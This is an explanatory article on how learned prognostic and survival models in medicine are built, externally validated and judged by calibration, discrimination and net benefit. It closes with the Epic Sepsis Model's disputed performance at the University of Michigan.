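# Using learned prognostic models in patient care: validation before use and the clinician's final decision

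## What is a learned prognostic model, and which decisions does it inform?

A prognostic model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to die, relapse or suffer some other health event within a given time. It is "learned" when developers use a fitting procedure that calculates, from past patients' records and outcomes, how much weight to give factors such as age, blood pressure or tumour size. Doctors use such models to judge which women need chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. Hospitals use them to spot ward patients who are about to deteriorate and to rank candidates for a donor liver.

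*Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) defines a diagnostic model as one that estimates the probability that a condition is present, and a prognostic model as one that estimates the probability of a health outcome developing over a specific period. For a patient with chest pain, a diagnostic model might estimate the probability of a heart attack, and a prognostic model the probability of death within 30 days. Tests can usually confirm or rule out a heart attack within hours, but whether the patient survives the 30 days can be learned only by waiting, and treatment in the meantime can change the outcome.

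The definition covers very different models. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) discusses the Nottingham Prognostic Index among its examples. The index combines tumour size, lymph node stage and tumour grade into a score that a doctor can work out by hand, and its developers had data on 387 women. By contrast, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 4.3 billion adjustable numbers, trained on a database that holds the records of more than 300 million patients.

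### Patients whose outcome nobody has seen yet

In most medical datasets, some patients' records end early. In an invented example, five patients have all had surgery for the same cancer. The event of interest is relapse, and the horizon, the period the prediction covers, is 12 months.

| Patient | What happens | What the data show at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Relapses in month 3 | Event |
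| Ben | Moves abroad in month 6, no relapse so far | Censored at month 6 |
| Carla | Relapses in month 9 | Event |
| David | Has no relapse in two years | No event |
| Eva | Relapses in month 20 | No event within the horizon |

Ben complicates the estimate because his follow-up ended before anyone could see whether he relapsed, which statisticians call censoring. The relapse risk is two in four (50%) if we leave him out and two in five (40%) if we count him as relapse-free. The standard Kaplan–Meier method instead counts Ben only for the time his doctors observed him. In month 3 one of five patients relapses, so 80% remain relapse-free. In month 9 one of the three patients still under observation relapses, which leaves two thirds of that 80%, or about 53%, so the estimated one-year risk is about 47%. The method assumes that Ben's departure was unrelated to his chance of relapse, which is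 not true of patients who stop attending because they are too ill.

Now suppose that David dies of a heart attack in month 8. He can no longer relapse, so his death is a competing risk, meaning an event that rules out the event of interest. An analyst who treats him like Ben, as someone who might still relapse unobserved, counts one relapse among the two remaining patients in month 9 and estimates a risk of 60%. Accounting for the fact that David can no longer relapse brings the estimate back to 47%. Collins and colleagues warn of this overestimation in cancer research. It matters most for old or frail patients, who often die of another cause first.

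### The Cox model and its successors

A survival model is a prognostic model for the time until an event, built to make use of patients like Ben. The most common one is the Cox proportional hazards model, which dates from 1972. It has the form

S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(b·x)

Here x is the list of a patient's characteristics, b is the list of weights the model has learned for them, and b·x is the sum of each characteristic multiplied by its weight. S₀(t) is the baseline survival, the probability that a patient with reference values on every characteristic is still free of the event at time t. S(t|x) is the same probability for a patient with characteristics x. Suppose the baseline survival at one year is 0.90 and a patient's b·x is 0.69. Then exp(0.69) is about 2, so the patient's one-year survival is about 0.90 squared, or 0.81. The patient's one-year risk is therefore about 19%, compared with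 10% for the reference patient.

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet had it. The model is called "proportional hazards" because the factor exp(b·x) multiplies the baseline hazard by the same amount at every moment, so the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant. To find the weights, the fitting procedure goes through the events one at a time and compares the patient who had the event with everyone still at risk just before it. Ben is included in the comparison for month 3 but has dropped out by month 9.

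Newer methods relax the Cox model's assumptions. A random survival forest grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resample of the patients. Each branch splits patients into groups whose survival differs as much as possible, and the forest averages the resulting survival curves. Gradient boosting, best known through the program XGBoost, adds trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of those before it. DeepSurv replaces the sum b·x with a neural network and keeps the rest of the Cox model, including proportional hazards. Developers don't need a survival model to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as death during this hospital stay. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 prognostic models that hospitals and clinics had put into use to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Of these, 29% were random forests,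 27% logistic regressions and 21% gradient boosting machines.

The extra flexibility has done little to improve predictions on ordinary clinical data. *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (Burk, Zobolas and colleagues, 2024) ran 19 methods on 34 datasets, and none significantly outperformed Cox regression. It left out deep learning, but *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* (Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson, 2026) included DeepSurv. On 70,289 Swedish stroke patients with 17 recorded characteristics, its four methods ranked patients almost equally well, scoring between 0.788 and 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only 500 patients, the Cox model scored 0.783 and XGBoost scored 0.715 even after tuning, though the uncertainty around both figures was wide. Both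 studies used data with few measurements per patient, so they do not show what a network might learn from scans or decades of records.

Generative models treat decades of medical records as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, Delphi-2M, on about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank research cohort and tested it unchanged on 1.9 million Danes. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. For cardiovascular disease it performed about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c. Another model, Curiosity, simulates possible continuations of a patient's record, which users can use to estimate the chance of death.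 Nagarathnam and colleagues report that it ranks patients well by risk of death (0.821 to 0.942 across hospice, hospital and outpatient settings), and they call for local calibration checks and prospective evaluation. They also note that health records can miss deaths at home, so a record that stops may belong to a patient who has died.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

Those scores measure discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Suppose a model gives four patients risks of death of 40%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the first and third die. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived makes four pairs, and in three of them the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. The AUC, the usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes, is the share of pairs ranked correctly, here 0.75. The c-index extends the idea to survival times.

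Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If 100 patients each have a predicted 20% risk of death and ten of them die, the model has overstated their risk twofold. Measures of ranking cannot detect this error, because doubling or halving every prediction leaves the patients in the same order. Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm*, found that the forest usually ranked patients better on the c-index, while the Cox model's predictions could be better calibrated. In a random sample of 109 articles presenting regression models, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, found that 80% reported discrimination (how well a model ranks patients) but only 28% reported calibration.

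Poor calibration causes harm at the threshold, the predicted risk at which staff do something different. With the model just described, a doctor who treats everyone above 15% will treat people whose real risk is 10%. The threshold also determines how many false alarms staff receive. Among 1,000 inpatients, of whom 20 will deteriorate, one threshold might flag 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, is then 16 out of 114, or 14%. A higher threshold might flag ten of the 20 and only 20 of the rest. One alert in three would then be right, but ten deteriorating patients would go unflagged. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to do a needless check. A measure called net benefit expresses this comparison as a single number.

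### How a score reaches a decision

A doctor cannot decide whether to treat a patient from a risk estimate alone. The usual approach, as Steyerberg and colleagues describe it, is to assume that a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If a drug removes a quarter of the risk, it takes a patient at 40% down to 30% and a patient at 4% down to 3%. Treating 100 patients would then prevent ten events in the higher-risk group and one in the lower-risk group, so an expensive or harmful drug may be worth giving only to the higher-risk group. The argument is sound as far as the assumption holds, but the treatment effect, the difference between a patient's outcome with and without the treatment, comes from clinical trials and not from the prognostic model.

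Scores enter care in four main ways, which leave the clinician different amounts of room.

- **Information for a conversation.** Doctor and patient look at the estimate together and weigh it with everything else they know. A Dutch decision aid in the review by Saelmans and colleagues, for instance, gives women who have had a caesarean their chance of a successful vaginal birth.
- **An alert.** The software runs in the background and notifies staff when a patient's risk crosses the threshold, as one American hospital system did with a random forest for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
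- **A rule in a protocol.** The risk group determines the care on offer. In the STarT Back trial, which Steyerberg and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people with back pain either to care matched to their predicted risk of lasting disability or to the best unmatched care. Disability fell further in the matched group, and the care cost less.
- **A rank in a queue.** Where there is not enough for everyone, the score sets the order, as it does on waiting lists for liver transplants. Emergency departments order their queues in a similar way with the Manchester Triage System, although experts drew up its urgency categories and no one fitted them to patient data.

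A clinician and patient discussing a model's estimate can notice if it looks odd, but an estimate that ranks patients in a queue takes effect directly, so an error can move one patient down the list and another up. Developers often don't specify who should use their model. In the review by Saelmans and colleagues, they named no intended user for 30% of the models.

### From development to routine use

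Methodologists expect a model to pass through several stages before and after it informs care. During development, researchers fit the model to patient data. Internal validation estimates its performance in the same population, typically by refitting the model on resampled patients and testing it on those left out. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. An impact study compares care with the model to care without it, and monitoring checks whether performance declines as patients and treatments change.

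In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show why the first stage proves so little. Using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients, they built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten noise variables. They repeated this on samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and tested each model on the same patients used to build it. With all the data, the AUC was 0.815. In small samples it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was far too high. They also object to the phrase "validated model", because performance varies between hospitals and over time, and no single study can establish that a model will always work.

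Very few prediction models are in routine use, according to Collins and colleagues, who count more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (which they describe as diagnostic), more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19. Arshi and colleagues estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing prediction models across all of medicine by 2024. They extrapolated that total from a sample, and it includes diagnostic models; about three in five of the regression models sampled were prognostic.

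It is harder to say how many models reach patients. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, followed up the 109 sampled models. Its survey received responses for 34 articles, and 17 of these reported clinical use, at a median of five sites. That half may overstate use, because researchers whose models are in use had more reason to reply. If none of the other models is in use, the share drops to 16%, and five sites falls short of routine use. *The Inclusion and Intended Use of Prediction Models in Clinical Guidelines* (De Kanter, Vernooij and colleagues, 2026) also found few models, with nine across 20 guidelines from four countries. The guidelines often recommended them for settings or patients other than those their developers intended.

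More worrying for patients, most models in clinical use have no published external validation after development. Arshi and colleagues found 17 models in use, of which four had such a validation and none had a published impact study. They followed only regression models, but the review by Saelmans and colleagues, which also covers machine learning, found external validation for only 27% of implemented models. Some fields have no impact studies. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a 2026 review, identified 77 models in 106 studies but found no study of whether using them helps patients.

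One reason cancer models stall, according to Collins and colleagues, is that some developers never planned to put theirs into practice. Two thirds of the articles in the sample of 109 also did not present the final model, so other hospitals have no model to test.

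## How is a survival model tested on patients it has not seen?

A model nearly always performs better on the patients used to develop it than on new ones, because fitting picks up chance patterns as well as real ones. Developers estimate this difference by internal validation. In the bootstrap, they draw patients at random from their dataset, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. They refit the model on that sample, repeating every step of the original development, and compare its performance there with its performance on the original dataset. They repeat this about 500 times, then subtract the average difference from the original model's performance on the original dataset. In cross-validation, they split the dataset into parts, often ten, and predict the outcomes in each part with a model fitted to the others.

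Neither method tests the model on a new kind of patient. McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes*, show the consequence with a Cox model that estimates the risk of relapse or death within five years of breast cancer surgery from tumour size, tumour grade and the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer. They fitted it to 2,982 women from Rotterdam. On the same women, the AUC at five years was 0.721, and the bootstrap lowered it only to 0.720, since 1,275 events are plenty for three predictors. On 686 women from a German trial, it was 0.678. The bootstrap samples included only Rotterdam women, nearly half of whom had no cancer in their lymph nodes, whereas every German woman had some. Part of the drop may be chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the German figure (the range of values reasonably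 compatible with the data) runs from 0.62 to 0.74.

### Setting up the test

Before an external validation, researchers have to decide what the model is for. Therneau (2026), in *External Validation*, a guide for users of the statistical software R, imagines a model from a large trial in a disease with a high death rate. Doctors might use it to refer patients with less than six months to live to supportive care. For that purpose, the model does not need to distinguish a patient who will live one year from one who will live three. A research team might use the same model to choose patients for a trial of a long-term treatment, looking for those likely to live longer than a year. The two uses need different tests, and good results on one test are weak evidence that the model is suitable for the other use.

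Researchers who want to divide trial participants into risk groups only need a model to rank patients correctly by risk, but a doctor who tells a patient her chances needs the predicted probability to be accurate.

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say the test dataset should match the patients, setting and moment of intended use. UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its participants doesn't show how a model performs in 80-year-olds. A model that surgeons will use before an operation must not rely on anything staff record during it. Follow-up must also be as long as the prediction horizon. Researchers can't test a ten-year prediction if they observed only a handful of patients beyond four years. Collecting new data makes these conditions easier to meet but takes years. Existing hospital records are cheaper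 but may lack a predictor or the date of the event.

The researchers then apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, because they would be testing a different model if they adjusted any weight to fit the new patients. For a Cox model, they need both the weights and the baseline survival at the horizon. In the Rotterdam model, the baseline five-year survival is 0.804 for a woman with a tumour of at most 20 mm, a grade of 1 or 2 and no affected lymph nodes, so her five-year risk is 19.6%. For a woman with a 30 mm tumour of grade 3 and no affected nodes, the sum of the weights is 0.342 + 0.362 = 0.704, and her risk is 1 − 0.804^exp(0.704), or about 36%.

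Without the baseline survival, outsiders can still check how well the model ranks patients, but they cannot calculate anyone's risk. Many published reports omit it, according to McLernon and colleagues, partly because it is an optional output of the statistical software. For others to test a neural network or a random forest, its developers usually have to share the program or give researchers access to a server that runs it.

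Researchers must also decide how to handle missing values, since in any dataset some patients lack a predictor, such as a blood test that nobody ordered. These patients should stay in the validation data because the hospital that uses the model will have patients like them, and they often differ from those who had the test. If the developers specified how the program should handle a missing value, Riley and colleagues recommend testing that method. Most developers did not, so researchers have to try several plausible methods, such as filling in an average or estimating the value from the patient's other data. The method cannot rely on information from later in the record, because a program at the bedside would not have it.

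### What the measures show and miss

The researchers now have a predicted risk for every patient and a record of what happened to them. The table gives McLernon and colleagues' results for the German women.

| Measure | What it tells | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's c-index | How often the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk | 0.652 | Whether the risks are right; it also shifts with the length of follow-up |
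| Uno's c-index | The same, with weights that correct for censoring | 0.634 | Whether the risks are right |
| Time-dependent AUC | How often a patient with an event before five years had a higher predicted risk than a patient without one | 0.678 | Whether the risks are right, and the order of events within the five years |
| Observed/expected ratio | Observed risk divided by average predicted risk | 1.02 | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
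| Calibration slope | Whether predictions are too extreme (below 1) or too close together (above 1) | 1.06 | Whether predictions are too high or too low overall |
| Calibration curve | How often the event occurred at each level of predicted risk | Off by 3 percentage points on average | Errors for subgroups with the same predicted risk |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between prediction and outcome | 0.225 | Whether ranking or calibration is at fault |

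Harrell's index uses only pairs in which the researchers know who had the event first. They cannot pair a patient who leaves the study in month 6 with one who relapses in month 9, because the first patient may have relapsed in month 7. Late events therefore appear in few pairs, and two hospitals with identical patients but different follow-up can get different results. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 may be a high value in fields with strong predictors, and 0.6 in fields where prediction is harder.

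Researchers find the calibration slope by fitting a new Cox model to the validation patients, with the old model's b·x as its only predictor. The slope is the weight of that predictor. A value below 1 means the old model's low predictions are too low and its high ones too high, which is typical of a model fitted to too few patients.

Researchers need both the slope and the observed/expected ratio. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio was almost perfect at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72 because the model exaggerated high risks. They also tested an eight-predictor model for breast cancer recurrence on the same 686 German women. Its slope was acceptable at 1.10, but recurrence was 27% more common than the model predicted. This model ranked the women a little better than the three-predictor model in the table, with a five-year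 AUC of 0.71, but its predicted risks were much further from the observed risks.

A properly drawn calibration curve would have revealed both problems. Many researchers plot ten dots, one for each tenth of the patients. In the heart attack data, nine of those dots lay below a predicted risk of 20%, so the plot hid most of the range where the model was wrong. A smoothed curve through all the patients made the error visible. The error may be harmless, because doctors would probably treat a patient at 40% risk the same way as a patient at 60%, and the predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where a difference in risk is more likely to change the treatment. Riley and colleagues also want researchers to repeat the measurements in subgroups, such as ethnic groups, since a model can be right on average and wrong for a minority.

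The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% scores 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it does not, and the Brier score is the average over all patients. It is hard to interpret on its own, because a useless model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when one in ten does. A scaled version measures the improvement over that model, with 100% for perfect predictions. It was 10% for the German women.

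### Censored patients and competing deaths

By five years, 285 of the 686 German women had relapsed or died, and another 280 had left observation without either event. Dropping those 280 gives a risk of 285 in 406, or 70%. Counting them as event-free gives 285 in 686, or 42%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 51%, and the model's average prediction was 50%. The first method would make a well-calibrated model appear to underestimate risk badly, and the second would make it appear to overestimate risk. Therneau calls ignoring censoring "disastrous" and says he finds it too often in practice.

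One correction is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which transfers the weight of a patient who leaves to those still under observation. Of the five patients in the previous section, Ana relapsed in month 3, Ben moved abroad in month 6 and Carla relapsed in month 9. When Ben left, four patients, including him, were under observation, so the chance of remaining was three in four. Carla, David and Eva each count as 1/0.75, or 1.33 patients, while Ana, who relapsed before Ben left, counts as one. The relapses add up to 2.33 out of 5, or 47%, which matches the Kaplan–Meier result. Uno's c-index and the time-dependent AUC use weights of this kind.

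A simpler check avoids the problem. Researchers add up the risk that the model predicts for each patient over the time that patient was observed, and compare the total with the actual number of events. For the German women, the model predicted 280 events and 285 occurred.

Competing risks also distort the measures. Treating David's fatal heart attack as censoring raised the estimated relapse risk from 47% to 60%, so a model that correctly predicts 47% would have an observed/expected ratio of 1.29 and look badly calibrated. Replacing the Kaplan–Meier method with the Aalen–Johansen method, which accounts for competing risks, corrects this. The AUC and net benefit calculations count David as a patient who did not relapse.

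### How many patients a test needs

A small validation study can make a good model look bad. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. The model's predicted risks were exactly right by design. Even so, at a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

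An older rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for each measure separately. Researchers choose how precise they want the estimate to be and state what they expect to find, usually on the basis of the development study. For the observed/expected ratio the formula is

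n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Here φ is the share of patients who will have the event, and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance. In the covid-19 example φ is 0.43. An SE of 0.056 gives a confidence interval from about 0.90 to 1.12 around a ratio of 1, and the formula gives 0.57 / (0.43 × 0.056²), or 423 patients. Estimating the c-index takes only 347 patients, but the study needs 949 to estimate the calibration slope. About 408 of those patients will deteriorate, twice as many as the rule of thumb suggests even for a calibration curve. A stricter target for the slope would raise the sample size to 2,137, which Riley and colleagues find hard to justify because the calibration curve would become only slightly more precise.

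These sample-size formulas apply to yes-or-no outcomes. For survival models, censoring makes a formula hard to derive, so researchers simulate validation datasets of a given size with realistic follow-up and dropout. If the estimates vary too much between the simulated datasets, they choose a larger size.

### From risk to decision: net benefit

Net benefit helps assess whether a doctor would decide better with the model, which ranking and calibration do not determine. It puts useful and needless treatments on one scale.

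Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of treating a patient who would not. A patient with risk p gains pB − (1 − p)H from treatment on average. The treatment threshold is the risk at which this gain is zero, above which treatment does more good than harm. At that risk, pB = (1 − p)H, so H/B = p/(1 − p). With a threshold of 20%, H/B is 0.25, so a doctor would accept up to four needless treatments for each useful one.

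Among n patients, suppose the model correctly flags TP patients (true positives) and wrongly flags FP (false positives). Treating them all produces a total gain of TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n and by B gives

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will have the event, and the risk threshold is 20%. Two models rank the patients in the same order, but one is well calibrated and the other predicts risks that are too high, so the second model puts more patients above the threshold.

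| Strategy | Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 250 | 70 | 180 | 0.070 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.025 |
| Same ranking, inflated risks | 500 | 88 | 412 | 0.088 − 0.412 × 0.25 = −0.015 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the calibrated model is as beneficial as finding 25 of the 100 patients and treating nobody unnecessarily. Following the inflated model would find 18 more patients but also treat 232 more people unnecessarily. The real risk among these 250 additional patients is about 7%, far below the 20% at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Treating nobody would be better than following the inflated model, even though both models have the same AUC. Recalibration could correct the inflated model's risk estimates.

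The threshold is a value judgement, and people differ on where to set it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that helps surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour. Clinicians from several countries judged thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Researchers therefore calculate net benefit for every threshold in such a range and plot the results as a decision curve, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody. They should choose the range beforehand, with clinicians and patients, because a model can look useful at thresholds that nobody would apply.

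For chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery, McLernon and colleagues used risk thresholds from 14% to 23%. At 23%, the three-predictor model had a net benefit of 0.267 among the Rotterdam women, against 0.262 for treating everyone. Among the German women, both figures were 0.362. The model offered no advantage for them at any threshold in the range, because every German woman had at least one affected lymph node and the model's formula gives even the mildest such case a risk of about 25%, above that range. The model was well calibrated in these women and ranked them moderately well, but using it would have meant chemotherapy for all of them, which a doctor could have recommended without it.

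A model that misestimates risk can still be useful. At every threshold, the heart attack model that exaggerated high risks had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, and its net benefit was positive at thresholds up to 44%. This was because its errors were at high risks, where they rarely changed the decision to treat.

If doctors already use a score, the new model has to beat it on the same patients. Comparing c-indices from different studies is misleading, because a varied group of patients is easier to rank than a uniform one. As Therneau recounts, Muchtar and colleagues compared four published models for light chain amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal proteins build up in organs, on the same 1,007 newly diagnosed patients. Ranking patients better doesn't guarantee better decisions. When McLernon and colleagues added a fourth predictor, the tumour's progesterone receptor level,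 the AUC among the German women rose from 0.678 to 0.704, but net benefit at the 23% threshold fell from 0.362 to 0.359.

Net benefit is calculated from past records. It assumes that staff will treat the patients the model flags and that treatment will help as much as the threshold implies. Only a trial can confirm these assumptions.

### When the sickest patients leave first

The standard way to calculate net benefit for a survival model uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which assumes that patients leave follow-up for reasons unrelated to their risk. This is plausible when they leave because the study ends, but not when the sickest patients drop out, a form of informative censoring.

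In *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models*, Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to measure how much early departures from a study can distort estimates of net benefit. In the simulation, 30% of patients had the event within five years, and those at highest risk were the most likely to leave early. Because the researchers had created the data, they knew the true net benefit. The standard estimate was too low by up to 29% at thresholds of 50% or less, and by up to 58% at a threshold of 75%, where the true value was smallest. The confidence intervals did not reflect this error, and in the worst case, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time contained it less than 1% of the time.

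Their correction refines the weights from Ben's example. The researchers fit a second survival model that predicts who leaves, and pass each departing patient's weight mainly to remaining patients with similar characteristics, rather than equally to everyone who stays. In the simulations the result was within 4% of the true value, and when dropout was random the method was as good as the standard one. It assumes that the data include every characteristic linking dropout to outcome, that every kind of patient has some chance of staying under observation, and that the dropout model is correct. Researchers cannot verify the first assumption from the data. The method was also less reliable at the 75% threshold, where the few patients above it were the most likely to leave, so a handful of people had very large weights.

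The correction can change whether a model appears useful. Farahmand and colleagues applied it to a breast cancer model in the same German trial, where the decision was whether to treat patients more intensively after surgery. Using the model was the best strategy at some relevant thresholds under the standard method, but treating everyone was better after the correction. Nobody knows the true net benefit in real patients, so this does not prove that the standard result was wrong. But a hospital should be wary of a decision curve if many patients dropped out and the researchers did not investigate why.

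### Current guidance

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) reviewed 32 performance measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the true ones. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly weigh the harms of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, met neither.

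They consider four items essential in any report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event. They advise against these:

- **Measures of correct classification:** accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Youden index, the diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient.
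- **Alternatives to the AUC:** the area under the precision-recall curve and the partial AUC.
- **Two measures of overall performance:** the discrimination slope and the mean absolute prediction error.

Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, illustrates the problem with the first group. In the example of 1,000 patients, the calibrated model correctly classifies 70 patients with the event and 720 without it, for an accuracy of 79%. Treating nobody is correct for 900 patients, an accuracy of 90%. This strategy scores higher even though it misses every patient in need, because accuracy gives a missed event and a needless treatment equal weight.

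The same thing happened with real data when Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 women. The model had underestimated the risk of cancer, so they corrected its probabilities. At a threshold of 10%, the corrected model missed about seven cancers instead of 20. But its accuracy dropped from 79% to 69%, and its F1 score also fell, because more women with benign tumours were now above the threshold for extensive surgery. Net benefit hardly changed. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the one with the wrong probabilities.

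The advice against the precision-recall curve is more contentious. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is the share of events that the model catches. Many machine-learning researchers prefer this curve for rare events, because a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUC is only supposed to measure ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve changes with how common the event is and leaves out the patients whom the model correctly spares from treatment. They would use net benefit to assess the harm from false alarms. Their argument against the summary number is convincing, but staff who answer the alerts still need to know how many will be false. Van Calster and colleagues do accept positive and negative predictive value as additional description if researchers report both.

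The review deals with yes-or-no outcomes but states that many of the principles should also hold for survival models. McLernon and colleagues recommend corresponding checks for survival models: a smoothed calibration curve at the prediction horizon, Uno's weighted measures of ranking, a scaled Brier score and a decision curve.

Two further documents help readers judge a published validation. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether by regression or machine learning. It replaces a 2015 checklist. A study can report everything and still have used poor methods. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a 2019 version, addresses this problem with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it.

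The 18 questions cover the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Several repeat points made above, such as whether the predictors would be available at the moment of use, there were enough patients, and the researchers handled censoring properly. Two address mistakes that are common in machine learning. One is data leakage, in which information from the development data gets into the test data, for instance because the same patient appears in both. The other is testing the model on artificially balanced data. When an event is rare, developers sometimes duplicate patients who had it, or discard patients who did not, until the two groups are similar in size. Results from a test on such data do not apply to a hospital where the event is rare.

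The reviews that Moons and colleagues drew on found that most studies of AI prediction models were at high risk of bias. The reasons included small samples, poor handling of missing data and inadequate measurement of performance.

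## Which models have failed in new settings?

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Epic Systems developed the model and released it in 2018 as part of its electronic record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. The first version was a logistic regression developed and tested on 405,000 patient encounters. It recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score crossed a threshold their hospital had set.

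### The first Epic model at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

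Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defining sepsis and its onset differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or who had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. They also left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had acted.

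Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis, because hospitals and departments bill differently. He also objected that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it, when a warning system is supposed to find the cases clinicians miss. He did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had used a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients but doesn't suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said they had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on, and it pointed to 183 septic patients in the study whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. In a statement printed by TechTarget,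 Epic responded to the complaint that the model was secret by saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula.

The reply about the threshold addresses the number of alerts but not the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the septic patients. Flagging the 183 patients would have helped if staff had then treated them sooner, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, and the company later acted on it. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents in which Epic recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and adopts a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset.

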